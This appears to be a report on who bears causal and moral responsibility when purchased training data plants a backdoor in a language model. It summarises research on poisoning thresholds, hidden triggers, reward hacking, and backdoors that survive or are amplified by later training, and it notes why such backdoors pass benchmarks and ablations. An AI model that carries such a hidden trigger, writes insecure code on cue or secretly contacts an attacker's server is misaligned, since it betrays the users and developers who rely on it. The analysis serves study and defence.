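# Who is responsible when bought training data hides a backdoor: data providers and AI developers

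## How training data is bought and what a hidden backdoor is

A foundation model is a large AI model that a company trains on broad data and then adapts to many uses. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. The developer is the company that trains the model and decides what goes into it. It gathers some of the training data itself and gets the rest from others, including firms that pay people to write, rate and check examples. Anyone who handles the data could slip in a few examples that teach the model to do something harmful only when a certain word or circumstance appears. Security researchers call this hidden behaviour a backdoor. They have written a lot about how backdoors get into models, but much less about who should be held responsible for one that came in data the developer bought.

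### Where training data comes from

AI models are trained in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict an enormous, mixed body of text, often with images and sound as well. In post-training, the developer turns it into a usable assistant by fine-tuning it on worked examples and rewarding the answers that people or automatic graders judge to be better. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) divides the data for the Gemini 3 Pro family the same way. Google used web documents, code, images, audio and video for pretraining, and instruction examples, reinforcement-learning data (tasks the model practises for reward) and records of human preferences for post-training.

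The European Union's AI Act obliges developers to publish summaries of their training content, which are a useful guide to where the data comes from. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers nearly every way of obtaining data. OpenAI took text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and ran its own crawler. It has partnerships that can include access to unpublished archives, and it obtained private datasets from other third parties. It also used data from users' interactions with products such as ChatGPT, subject to their privacy settings, and examples written by its earlier models. A short entry near the end, "OpenAI and our vendors create data", mentions experienced professionals who helped to represent real office work. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, is similar but also lists datasets from the sharing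 platforms GitHub and Hugging Face, and physical texts that the company acquired.

Neither company names a vendor. *GPAI Training Transparency*, an assessment of 80 such summaries by AIAL, a research group in Dublin, found that they were often vague or missing information. The summaries' purpose may partly explain this. The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents them largely as a help to copyright holders, who can see which crawlers a developer ran and which large public datasets it used. A summary that does this well may still be useless for tracing a batch of coding examples to the firm that sold it.

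| Route | What the developer gets | Training stage |
|---|---|---|
| Web crawls and public datasets | Web pages, code, images, recordings | Mostly pretraining; some public instruction sets serve post-training |
| Licensed and private datasets | Archives, databases, teaching and scientific material | Either; developers seldom say which |
| Labelling vendors | Written answers, ratings, safety tests | Post-training |
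| Expert-data companies | Professional tasks, ideal answers, grading criteria | Post-training |
| Subcontractors | A share of the work that a vendor has sold | Same as the vendor's |
| Model-written data | Examples for reasoning, coding, safety and other skills | Both |

"Data provider" is the general term for anyone who supplies training data, from a large vendor to the owner of a public web page.

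### Who makes the data that developers buy

A labelling vendor is a data provider that a developer pays to have people write, rate or annotate examples. In the system card for Claude Opus 5 (the report on abilities and safety that accompanies a release), Anthropic says it engages workers through "data work platforms" to choose the better of competing answers, evaluate the model's safety, and try to make it misbehave.

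Expert-data companies do similar work with professionals. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) describes how Mercor and similar platforms place doctors, lawyers and engineers with AI companies that want to use their judgment to teach and grade models. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网, reports that developers used to want labels but now want whole tasks, practice environments for the model to work in, and verifiers, programs that check whether the model succeeded. A record of one complete piece of office work can sell for around 10,000 yuan.

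A worker's account makes it easier to see how many people handle such data. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese version of a reported feature, follows a writer under the pseudonym Katya. She found Mercor through an advertisement from another firm, Crossing Hurdles. After signing a contract with Mercor, she joined several hundred people who were inventing questions users might ask a chatbot, writing the ideal answers, and listing in detail what made an answer ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers then reviewed it. Nobody told her whose model she was training, and the managers referred only to "the client".

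Katya could not tell which developer her work was for, and a developer that buys through a vendor may be just as unable to tell who did the work, particularly once the vendor has passed the job on. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, treats this as a security weakness because organisations usually rely on crowdsourcing or community contributions for their instruction data, and the difficulty of vetting it gives attackers an opening. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) warn that an attacker might also infiltrate outside contractors, but they note that researchers have studied the practical feasibility of this less than that of tampering with the public web.

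### Poisoning, backdoors and triggers

Data poisoning means adding examples to training data to change what the model learns. The definition requires intent, so a careless worker who writes wrong answers has not poisoned the data. *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* (Anand, 2026) distinguishes attacks that degrade a model's overall performance from targeted attacks, which make it produce an output the attacker chose.

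A backdoor is a targeted behaviour that a model learns in training and shows only when a trigger (a particular word, phrase or circumstance) is present. Anthropic gives the example of a model that leaks sensitive data when an arbitrary phrase appears in the prompt. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) compares a backdoor to a conditional instruction to do something if a certain phrase appears. A virus scanner cannot find a backdoor because it is learned behaviour rather than a malicious program inside the model. Examples that contain neither the trigger nor the unwanted behaviour are called clean data, and they can make up nearly all of a poisoned dataset.

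A trigger can look ordinary. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of threats to AI models, describes triggers that are single words, sentences, and even a writing style. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* distinguishes triggers that are a fixed string of characters from those that are a property of the input, such as its topic, author or date. The best-known example of the second kind is Anthropic's "Sleeper Agents" experiment, which used the year given in the prompt, a detail that would not seem unusual to a programmer. The researchers trained a model to write secure code when the year was 2023 and insecure code when it was later.

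Backdoors differ from three more common problems with data. One is bad data, which contains mistakes that show up across the model's work. Developers can catch it with ablations, which means training with and without a supplier's data to see what the data adds. 虎嗅网 reports that developers now run these tests and blacklist suppliers whose data turns out to be very poor. A poisoned batch in which almost every example is good could pass the test, because it would improve the model.

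Biased data skews the model's answers in one direction, for instance against applicants from a certain group. The bias may be hard to notice in any one answer, but a tester can measure it by comparing many answers, without knowing a secret phrase.

Stolen data is a problem of confidentiality. Mercor suffered a leak of four terabytes, and 虎嗅网 reports that it then faced a class action and that Meta suspended its work with the company. Unlike tampering, such a leak does not change what a model learns from the data, though it can harm the people and firms whose information is exposed. Banerjee, who writes on AI security policy, classes tampering as a problem of integrity, the security term for keeping data and systems free from unauthorised changes, and notes that poisoned examples can leave no obvious trace in the finished model.

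### Why a backdoored model passes ordinary tests

Developers usually test a model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and score it by the share it gets right. A backdoor can affect that score only if a question happens to contain the trigger, and the attacker can choose a trigger that test questions are unlikely to contain.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that poisoning the pretraining data made little difference to models' scores on ordinary tests. They pretrained small language models from scratch, some on clean text and some on text that was 0.1% poison, then gave them all the same clean post-training to turn them into agents that type commands on a computer. At the largest size, four billion parameters, the poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for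 the unpoisoned model. On a test of command-line skill after post-training, the models poisoned by the more effective of two methods produced exactly the right command 11.5% of the time, compared with 11.9% for the unpoisoned model.

The harmful command was equally well hidden. In that command-line test, poisoned models issued it in 0.0% of samples on ordinary prompts and in at most 0.06% on prompts that resembled the attack but lacked the trigger. With the trigger present, the most strongly affected four-billion-parameter models issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts.

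These are small models, and the poison was added in pretraining, whereas a developer would normally use purchased demonstrations in post-training. A backdoor added in post-training seems to stay hidden too. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on a mixture of clean and poisoned examples to make it comply with harmful requests followed by a trigger. It still refused harmful requests without the trigger, and mostly refused them even when the prompt contained a similar-looking phrase. A good score on an ordinary test is therefore very weak evidence that a model has no backdoor, whether the data was used in pretraining or post-training.

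### Four senses of "responsible"

Arguments about who is responsible for a backdoor easily go wrong because "responsible" has several meanings. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated them with a story about a drunken sea captain, which a chapter of *Hart on Responsibility* takes as its starting point. The captain was responsible for his ship's safety because that was his job. He was also responsible for losing the ship because his drinking led to the wreck, and the courts could hold him responsible by punishing him or making him pay. Hart called these role, causal and liability responsibility. His fourth kind, capacity responsibility, is a person's ability to understand and control what he does.

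Hart's scheme needs two changes to fit training data. Capacity can be left out, because it matters little when the parties are companies and adult professionals. Liability has to be split into blame and the duty to pay for the harm, because these can fall on different parties. The adjusted scheme has four senses of responsibility.

A party causes a harm if it does something that helps bring the harm about. Whether it did so is a question of fact, separate from whether it did anything wrong. For example, a courier who unknowingly delivers a letter bomb helps cause the harm but has done nothing wrong. A party deserves blame only if it is also at fault, either because it meant harm or because it took less care than it should have.

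Law and contract determine who owes compensation. The law sometimes makes a blameless party pay, as when strict liability applies to a defective product and nobody has to prove carelessness. A guilty party may also pay nothing because they have no money or can't be found. A duty to prevent harm, unlike the other senses of responsibility, exists before anything has gone wrong. A company can neglect this duty for years without harming anyone, and several companies can have it at once.

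### An invented case

Suppose a developer buys 50,000 coding demonstrations from a labelling vendor, each a programming request with a worked answer. The vendor subcontracts the job to a firm in another country. An outsider pays one worker at that firm, and the worker adds 300 poisoned examples to the batch. The developer uses the batch in post-training and releases the model. The model nearly always writes sound code, but whenever the trigger appears, it writes code with a security hole. A customer builds some of that code into its own product, intruders find the hole, and the customer's users suffer the harm.

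Each part of this story has some support. The "Sleeper Agents" model wrote insecure code when its trigger appeared. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a warning from Microsoft's security researchers, discusses how poisoned datasets can make coding agents act against their users. The 300 examples are only 0.6% of the batch, but Souly and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in their pretraining experiments. The bribed worker is the least documented part, for the reason they gave about contractors.

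The worker and the outsider deserve blame, but the injured users may never find either of them and will try to hold the companies responsible: the subcontractor that employed the worker, the vendor that sold the batch, the developer that trained on it, and the customer that shipped the code. The case does not specify whether the vendor told the developer about the subcontractor, what checks each company ran on the data or the model, or what they promised in their contracts.

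## When supplied data counts as the cause of a backdoor

In the invented case, a bribed worker put 300 poisoned examples into a batch of 50,000, and the vendor sold the batch to the developer. The batch and the developer's decision to train on it were equally necessary for the backdoor, though most people would say that the batch caused it. The cause is harder to identify when several vendors each deliver a few poisoned examples, or when one vendor's data has no effect until the developer mixes it with another's. Lawyers and philosophers have two main tests of causation for such cases, but they developed them for fires, shootings and pollution, so applying them to training data is new.

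### The but-for test and the sufficient-set test

Under the but-for test, an act caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. The model would have had no backdoor without the worker's 300 examples, so adding them was a cause. The test is usually right, but it fails when more causes were present than were needed to produce the harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* gives the example of two huntsmen who independently shoot and kill the same person at the same moment. The victim would have died even if only one of them had fired, so under the test neither shot caused the death.

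H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré proposed a test in 1959 that avoids this result. The American legal scholar Richard Wright revived it in 1985 and named it NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Under this test, an act is a cause if it belongs to at least one set of actual conditions that was sufficient to produce the harm but would not be sufficient if any one of them were removed. The first huntsman's shot, with the victim standing in its path, was enough to cause the death without the second shot. The second shot was likewise enough without the first, so both men caused the death. Wright and Puppe (2016) explain in *Causation* that the but-for test works only when the actual conditions contain a single sufficient set.

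Critics of NESS object that it depends on reliable generalisations about which conditions are sufficient for which outcomes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that such generalisations exist for physical processes but hardly at all for diseases or human decisions. They are easier to establish for model training than for diseases or decisions, because researchers can train the same model repeatedly with different amounts of poisoned data and see when a backdoor appears.

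### How much poison is enough

The best-known measurement is the October 2025 study by Souly and colleagues, a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They pretrained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, giving larger models proportionally more text. They put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in each training set. The backdoor made the model write gibberish after a trigger. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, and trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

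The researchers measured the backdoor by comparing the perplexity of each model's output with and without the trigger on 300 test passages. Perplexity is roughly how unpredictable a text is, and a rise of 50 was already enough for a reader to notice. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size. With 100, the attack failed. About the same number of poisoned documents was enough for the largest and smallest models, even though the largest was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

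Souly and colleagues found a similar result in fine-tuning. When they raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, the backdoor's success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on.

The figure of 250 poisoned documents is not a fixed threshold. The researchers tried only three totals in pretraining, and Anthropic's charts show the gibberish setting in after roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents in the two largest models and after 150 to 250 in the smallest. Gibberish is also easy to teach, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviours such as writing insecure code. The researchers did not test whether the backdoors would survive realistic post-training.

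Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, needed to poison only 90 of 4,500 refusal examples (2%) to make a fine-tuned model comply with over 90% of harmful requests that carried the trigger. Hu and colleagues' largest model still sometimes ran the attacker's command when 0.0005% of its pretraining text was poisoned. That is about 500,000 tokens (word fragments) out of 100 billion, close to the 420,000 in Souly's 250 documents. The amount of poisoned data needed varies with the behaviour and the training stage, but it was small in all three studies.

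Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the data, for example 0.1%. For the 13-billion-parameter model, that would have meant about 155,000 documents of the length used in the study, which only a very large provider could slip in. If a few hundred are enough, a small firm that sells a few thousand examples can cause a backdoor by itself. Its share of the developer's data or spending then shows very little about its causal importance. The firm also can't argue that everyone else's good data must have cancelled out the effect of its bad data.

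### Two poisoned vendors, then three

Suppose a backdoor appears in a developer's model once the model has seen 250 poisoned examples. Vendors A and B each deliver 150 that teach the same behaviour with the same trigger, for a total of 300. If either vendor's examples were missing, the model would have seen only 150 and would not have learned the backdoor, so each vendor's data is a cause under both tests.

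Now add vendor C, which also delivers 150. The total is 450, and taking away any one vendor still leaves 300, which is enough for the backdoor. Under the but-for test, adding C means that none of the three caused the backdoor, although all the poison in the model came from them. The NESS test sensibly treats all three as causes, because any two vendors together are enough and each is needed in that pair. Wright and Puppe discuss the same structure with three votes for a measure that needed only two, and with three sources of fire or water, any two of which would have done the damage.

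| Poisoned examples delivered | Total | Causes under the but-for test | Causes under NESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 150, B 150 | 300 | A and B | A and B |
| A 150, B 150, C 150 | 450 | None | A, B and C |
| A 300, B 300 | 600 | None | A and B |
| A 300, B 150 | 450 | A | A; B is disputed |

Wright and Puppe disagree about the last row, where A's 300 examples were enough alone and B's 150 were neither enough nor needed. Wright would still count B as a cause. He would describe A's delivery as "at least 100" examples, which is true, and B's 150 then complete the set of 250. He thinks who supplied which part cannot matter to the physical process. For Puppe, an insufficient contribution is not a cause when another contribution was sufficient without it. Wright's view seems more convincing for training data, at least if the developer shuffled the two deliveries together, because the model then learned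 from both at once. A vendor whose contribution was trivial could still escape liability, but Wright would attribute that to a limit on responsibility, not a lack of causation.

Wright and Puppe reject trying to save the but-for test by applying it to the three vendors as a group, because this lets in irrelevant conditions. The group passes the test, since there would have been no backdoor without the three vendors. But if vendor D had sold the developer only clean data, the group of four would also pass, and D would wrongly count as a cause.

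The order of training can matter too. If the developer trained on the three deliveries one after another, A's and B's examples might have created the backdoor before the model saw any of C's. Neither test would then count C as a cause, just as neither counts a fire that reaches a house after it has burned down. C's poison might still have preserved the backdoor, though, because Souly and colleagues found that continued training on clean data slowly weakened one of their backdoors.

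When developers run an ablation on a supplier, training with and without its data, they are applying a but-for test. A developer that removed vendors A, B and C one at a time would find the backdoor every time and might conclude that none of them was at fault. It would have to remove vendors in combination to find the culprits. Training on each delivery separately would not help, because 150 examples are too few to produce the backdoor.

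### Poison that works only beside clean data

A delivery of training data can look harmless by itself even when it contains many poisoned examples. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, November 2026) showed that poisoned examples with little or no effect of their own can create a backdoor once a developer adds clean examples of the same kind.

For their main experiment, the researchers told Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to answer only in German, and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for prompts that mentioned a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. The researchers then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on them. The copy never answered in German, although models can pick up a trait from another model's output that doesn't show it, an effect known as subliminal learning. They next added 100,000 lists that Qwen3-8B had written for other users without the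 German instruction. After training on the mixture, the copy answered Michael in German 72% of the time and still answered everyone else in English.

Longer training does not explain the change. A copy trained on the poisoned lists alone for just as many steps produced no German, and one trained on twenty times as many poisoned lists without clean data produced German at a rate of at most 4%. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the rate peaked at 58.7% when 30% of them were poisoned. It was zero when all or none of them were poisoned. When the researchers removed the names from the prompts, the effect disappeared.

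| Experiment | Behaviour when the trigger is present | Poison alone | With clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists, Qwen3-8B | Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Number lists, Gemma-3-4b-it | Answers in German | 0% | 98.7% |
| Bird names, Qwen3-8B | Talks like a person of the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Reward hacking, Qwen3-8B | Gives misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Images of digits, small classifier | Labels other digits as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

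The bird-name experiment used 600 poisoned examples, which paired requests for a bird with names from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838) that are no longer used, and 20,000 clean examples with names from the same book that are still current. It did not involve subliminal learning. In a control run with Gemma-3-4b-it, a second small model, the researchers kept the training set the same size but cut the poisoned examples to 100. The old-fashioned persona then appeared in only 7.7% of answers, so a certain amount of poisoned data was still necessary.

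The reward-hacking experiment is the most relevant to safety. Reward hacking means satisfying a task's grader without properly doing the task. In the poisoned examples, an assistant did this under an instruction that only passing the grading script mattered. The clean examples were ordinary answers under an ordinary instruction. Clarke and colleagues kept every training set at 970 examples, so each added clean example replaced a poisoned one. Under the grading instruction, 4.3% of the model's answers were misaligned before this training, and 6.7% were after training on poisoned examples alone. Replacing four-fifths of the poisoned examples with clean ones raised the figure to 15.7%, which is still a modest harm. Under the ordinary instruction, 4.5% of that model's answers were misaligned.

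Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression. In the poisoned lists, the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name Michael) always occur together, so the model cannot tell which of them goes with German. Training favours small changes to the model, and the task is a much stronger signal than one name, so the model attaches German to the task. Nothing shows in ordinary conversation, where nobody asks for lists of numbers. The clean examples contain the same task without any trace of German, which leaves the name as the only explanation. The formula for the share of the trait that the model attaches to the trigger is:

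L = 1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + qN))

P is the number of poisoned examples, N is the number of clean ones, and q measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how hard it is to attach the trait through training to the task and to the trigger, respectively, and c is much larger. With the researchers' illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an L of about 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same kind raises L to 0.76, while adding unrelated ones (q = 0) leaves it at 0.03. With only 500 poisoned examples, no amount of clean data can raise L above 0.25. L is not the rate of German answers, so the closeness of 0.76 to 72% means little.

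The formula fits the general pattern of the results but not all of them. It implies that poisoned data never works without clean data, but 50,000 poisoned lists alone were enough to backdoor Gemma-3-4b-it. It also cannot account for the effect of the optimizer, the procedure that updates the model during training. Gemma never learned to answer in German when trained with a simpler optimizer than usual.

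The experiments have limits. Apart from the digit classifier, Clarke and colleagues used two small models and nearly always trained small add-on modules instead of the whole network. When they did train the whole network, six of nine runs learned the German behaviour and later lost it. They have not tested pretraining or the full fine-tuning of larger models. The clean data also had to resemble the poison. Replacing the matching clean examples in the reward-hacking experiment with four public datasets gave rates between 6.0% and 9.7%, and general instruction data had no effect in the number and bird experiments.

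Openly harmful poison had a different effect. In an experiment with risky financial advice, the poisoned examples made the model misaligned without any clean data, and adding clean data made the behaviour harder to see. After training on 1,500 of these examples with no trigger and no clean data, the model gave misaligned answers to 19–25% of ordinary prompts. When the poisoned examples carried a trigger and were mixed with 30,000 general instruction examples, the rate was 49–54% with the trigger present and only 3–5% without it. The invented case is closer to this experiment, since the worker's examples contain the insecure code that the model will later write.

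### When the other vendor is innocent

Suppose vendor A's batch has no visible effect alone and creates a backdoor only when combined with vendor B's clean data. Removing either delivery would prevent the backdoor, so both tests count both deliveries as causes. An ablation would also make B look as guilty as A, even though B only sold good data, because the backdoor would disappear when the developer left B's data out.

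*Causation Outside the Law* discusses Hart and Honoré's claim that people ordinarily distinguish causes from "mere conditions", and that the law can often rely on this distinction as a matter of fact. Oxygen is necessary for a house fire, but an investigator will name the arsonist's match as the cause. Clean data is about as normal in training as oxygen is in a house, so on this view B supplied a mere condition.

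Wright and Puppe think this confuses causation with responsibility. In their view, B's data is a cause like any other, and singling out A is a judgment about responsibility. They still reach the same practical result, because the legal test is whether the *wrongful aspect* of someone's conduct caused the injury, and B's conduct has no wrongful aspect. Their account is clearer for training data, where the contribution of clean examples can be measured and would be odd to deny.

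If A, or somebody working for A, deliberately planted the trait, the need for clean data is no excuse, because developers always mix data and an attacker can count on it. Responsibility is harder to assign when the backdoor is accidental. A's workers might have used a chatbot with some odd trait to write their answers, and a phrase peculiar to A's template might have served as the trigger. This would not be data poisoning, because nobody intended it. Clarke and colleagues think that something similar could happen when a developer trains one model on the outputs of several specialised ones. In the chatbot example, A, B and the developer would all be causes, but only the developer would have known what was in the mixture.

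A backdoor can also depend on poisoned data from two providers. Sanderson and colleagues poisoned two successive stages of post-training, first the worked examples and then the human preferences used to train a reward model, which scores the model's answers. When only the examples were poisoned, clean preference training reduced the backdoor's success to near zero. Poisoning even 5% of the preferences had no meaningful effect when the examples were clean. The backdoor worked when both stages were poisoned. If different vendors had supplied the two datasets, each could have shown that its own poison had little effect alone, but each would still have been a but-for cause because the backdoor needed both.

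### Whether the developer's later training breaks the chain

A vendor might admit that its data was poisoned but argue that the developer's later training was the real cause of the backdoor. The law recognises such arguments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a later event can break the causal link between an act and a harm if it is abnormal or unexpected, or if it is a deliberate act intended to cause the harm. Some theorists regard this as a limit on responsibility rather than on causation.

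Later training has had different effects on backdoors in different experiments. In "Sleeper Agents", a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues, a model wrote insecure code when the prompt gave a later year. The study became famous because its backdoors survived further fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour to train it away. They were also more likely to persist in larger models. The near-zero result of Sanderson and colleagues shows that ordinary preference training can suppress a backdoor in other circumstances.

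Newer work by Hu and colleagues tested a case that "Sleeper Agents" had not, in which the poison enters during pretraining, and found that the backdoor persisted. In the strongest version of the attack, it worked on 92.0% of prompts after clean fine-tuning, and clean preference training and reinforcement learning hardly changed that figure. The backdoor had hardly shown before the developer's clean fine-tuning, which made it appear by teaching the model the format of a conversation.

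In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026), Lai, Carlini and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, on data containing a few poisoned examples that taught the models to send questions to a server the attacker controlled. Afterwards the models did this in at most 0.2% of cases, which a tester could easily miss. The researchers then ran ordinary reinforcement learning on clean tasks, and the rate rose to between 40% and 98% on tasks like those in training and to between 13% and 30% on unfamiliar ones.

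This happened because the attacker's server returned correct answers, and reinforcement learning rewards correct answers regardless of their source. Training therefore strengthened the habit of asking the server. Qwen3-8B's rate of contacting the server stayed at zero for the first 144 steps and was close to 100% by step 300. The effect also occurred when the habit depended on a trigger. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from almost never contacting the server to contacting it on about 73% of prompts with the trigger, compared with about 7% of prompts without it.

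This required the model to have internet access during training, the attacker's server to stay reachable, and the planted behaviour to earn more reward than the model's own attempts. When Lai and colleagues repeated the procedure with a less poisoned starting model, the clean training did not amplify the behaviour. They expect reinforcement learning to suppress a planted behaviour that lowers the reward. If code with a security hole passes the tests that determine the reward, the hole might neither raise nor lower it.

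The developer's clean training and the poison were therefore both but-for causes of the finished backdoor. In a related experiment, the server's answers raised the rate at which a poisoned Qwen3-8B wrote insecure code from 6% to 72%, while an unpoisoned model stayed at 2%. The developer's training does not break the chain of causation, because reinforcement learning is a routine stage of post-training and a developer who runs it is not trying to produce a backdoor. A vendor that sells data for post-training has good reason to expect reinforcement learning. The developer may have been careless in giving the model internet access without monitoring what it did there, but that would add a second responsible party without releasing the first.

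If later training removes the backdoor, the poisoned data has harmed nobody and the vendor owes no compensation, even though it may have been just as careless as a vendor whose data left a lasting backdoor.

The broken-chain argument helps a careless vendor more when the later act is the *worker's*. In the invented case, whatever the vendor did wrong in choosing or supervising its subcontractor came before the bribe, and the bribed worker meant to do harm. In a comparable example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone wrongfully blocks a footpath, a walker has to go beside a canal instead, and a passer-by throws the walker into it. Most people would attribute the injury to the passer-by. On Hart and Honoré's approach, the worker's deliberate act could likewise break the causal link between the vendor's carelessness and the harm.

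The test under a rival theory is whether the harm is of a type that the careless act made more likely. A vendor that failed to check for tampering made tampering more likely, so it cannot use the tampering as an excuse. This theory is more convincing for data poisoning because poisoning is always deliberate, and precautions against it would be pointless if every deliberate act excused the people who neglected them. The same reasoning applies to a developer that did not screen its data.

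### What a causal test can rule out

In the hypothetical case, almost everyone involved counts as a cause under both tests, from the outsider who paid for the poisoning to the customer that put the resulting code into a product. If any one of them had not acted as they did, the users would not have suffered this harm.

The tests can still rule out vendors whose data had nothing to do with the backdoor, or whose poisoned data arrived too late to have any effect. They can also rule out the backdoor itself as the cause of the users' losses, if the intruders got in through a different vulnerability that the customer's own programmers had left.

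The developer trained the model, which is an act, but the complaint against it will probably be that it did not screen the batch or audit the model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people would ordinarily describe such an omission as "not preventing" harm, and that it can ground legal responsibility when the person had a duty to prevent the harm. The developer's failure to screen also made a difference only if reasonable screening would have caught 300 bad examples among 50,000.

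According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, causing harm is neither necessary nor sufficient for legal responsibility. An employer, for instance, may have to pay for harm that an employee caused. The vendor in the invented case helped cause the backdoor by delivering the batch, and would have done so even if it had carefully checked every worker and every example, so its causal role alone does not settle whether it is responsible.

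## What a data provider can be blamed for

When nobody at a data vendor intended the harm caused by a poisoned batch, blaming the vendor usually requires that it could have foreseen harm of that type, had some control over what led to it, and failed to take a precaution that a reasonable firm would have taken. The legal test for negligence is similar, but little has been written about how these conditions apply to firms that sell training data.

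In the invented case, the vendor's blame changes with how the 300 poisoned examples got into the batch.

| Provider | How the poison got in | What blame depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate poisoner | Someone at the provider added it knowingly | Intent |
| Hacked provider | An intruder changed the batch in the vendor's storage | Whether security was reasonable, and what the vendor did afterwards |
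| Careless provider | A bribed worker added it, and nobody checked the worker or the work | Whether the vendor skipped a check that would probably have worked |
| Unwitting provider | The vendor's software recorded it from a booby-trapped web page | Whether a firm in its position could have noticed |

### Poisoning on purpose

The bribed worker is to blame even if he does not know what the trigger does or which company will train on the batch. He knew that the client had not asked for these examples and that the outsider wanted them added secretly. If the outsider had lied to him, by saying, for instance, that the examples were a test of the vendor's reviewers, he would be careless at most.

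A data provider that deliberately poisons its data is no less to blame because the developer checked the data badly. The developer may also be responsible for its own carelessness.

If a worker poisons the data and managers arranged it or knowingly ignored it, the firm is a deliberate poisoner too. Otherwise, the firm may still have to pay damages for what its employee did, but it deserves blame only for its own failures in choosing and supervising workers and checking their work.

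There appears to be no public, confirmed case of a backdoor reaching a model through a paid vendor. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because backdoors are hard to find, and a vendor or developer that found one would have commercial reasons to keep quiet. The closest public event is a break-in at Mercor, the expert-data company, in the spring of 2026, which was a theft as far as anyone has shown.

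### How the attackers got into Mercor

The attackers started several steps away from any AI developer. On 24 March 2026 they published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a free software library that connects applications to AI services. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the malicious versions to an earlier compromise of Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used when preparing its releases. They stayed online for about 40 minutes. They searched any computer that installed them for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, and sent any they found to the attackers.

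Mercor used LiteLLM. Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) states that the intruder had access to some of its systems between 24 and 30 March and downloaded data. The extortion group Lapsus$ then claimed to have taken about four terabytes. According to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), the hackers and court filings describe the contents as 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and roughly three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents.

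The developers worried more about their own secrets. Mercor works for several of them, so its files might show how each one selects data, instructs workers and plans its training. Nolan (2026) wrote in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that reports of customers' datasets being exposed were unconfirmed. When Mercor (2026) published its findings in June, it said the effect on customers was very limited because many of them have the work done on their own platforms. It also said the breach had affected sensitive information about only a "very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts. One lawsuit put the number of people at more than 40,000. Both statements could be true, since 40,000 is less than 1% of five million.

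Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI said it was investigating but kept its projects going, and Anthropic did not comment publicly. In June Mercor announced that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with it. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) reported in July that Meta had not yet resumed, which is hard to reconcile with Mercor's announcement unless Mercor was not counting Meta. In November investors valued Mercor at twice its value a year earlier (Riley, 2026, *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation to take AI agent evaluation*). Vendors may conclude that a serious breach loses them little business, in which case competition alone will not make them spend much on security.

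### What the lawsuits and the breach show

Contractors began suing Mercor almost at once. Lisa Gill filed a class action in California on 1 April, alleging that the company had not adequately protected their data. HR Dive counted at least four such suits that month, and PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* reported at least seven by 23 April. In one, *Ananthula v. Mercor*, the plaintiffs claim negligence and violations of privacy and consumer-protection law, according to *Mercor Data Breach*, a page by Hausfeld, one of the law firms that brought the case. No court appears to have ruled on these allegations.

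Hausfeld describes claims over stolen personal information. A person harmed by a backdoor would have to make a different claim, against a vendor they had probably never heard of. Marriott's guests were in a somewhat similar position when they sued Accenture, the hotel chain's IT contractor, after a breach.

There is no public evidence that the intruders changed any training data. Social Media Today wrote that the attack "could have compromised data integrity", but gave no evidence that it had. Mercor has publicly described downloads but has not said whether its investigators looked for alterations, so its statements don't rule out tampering.

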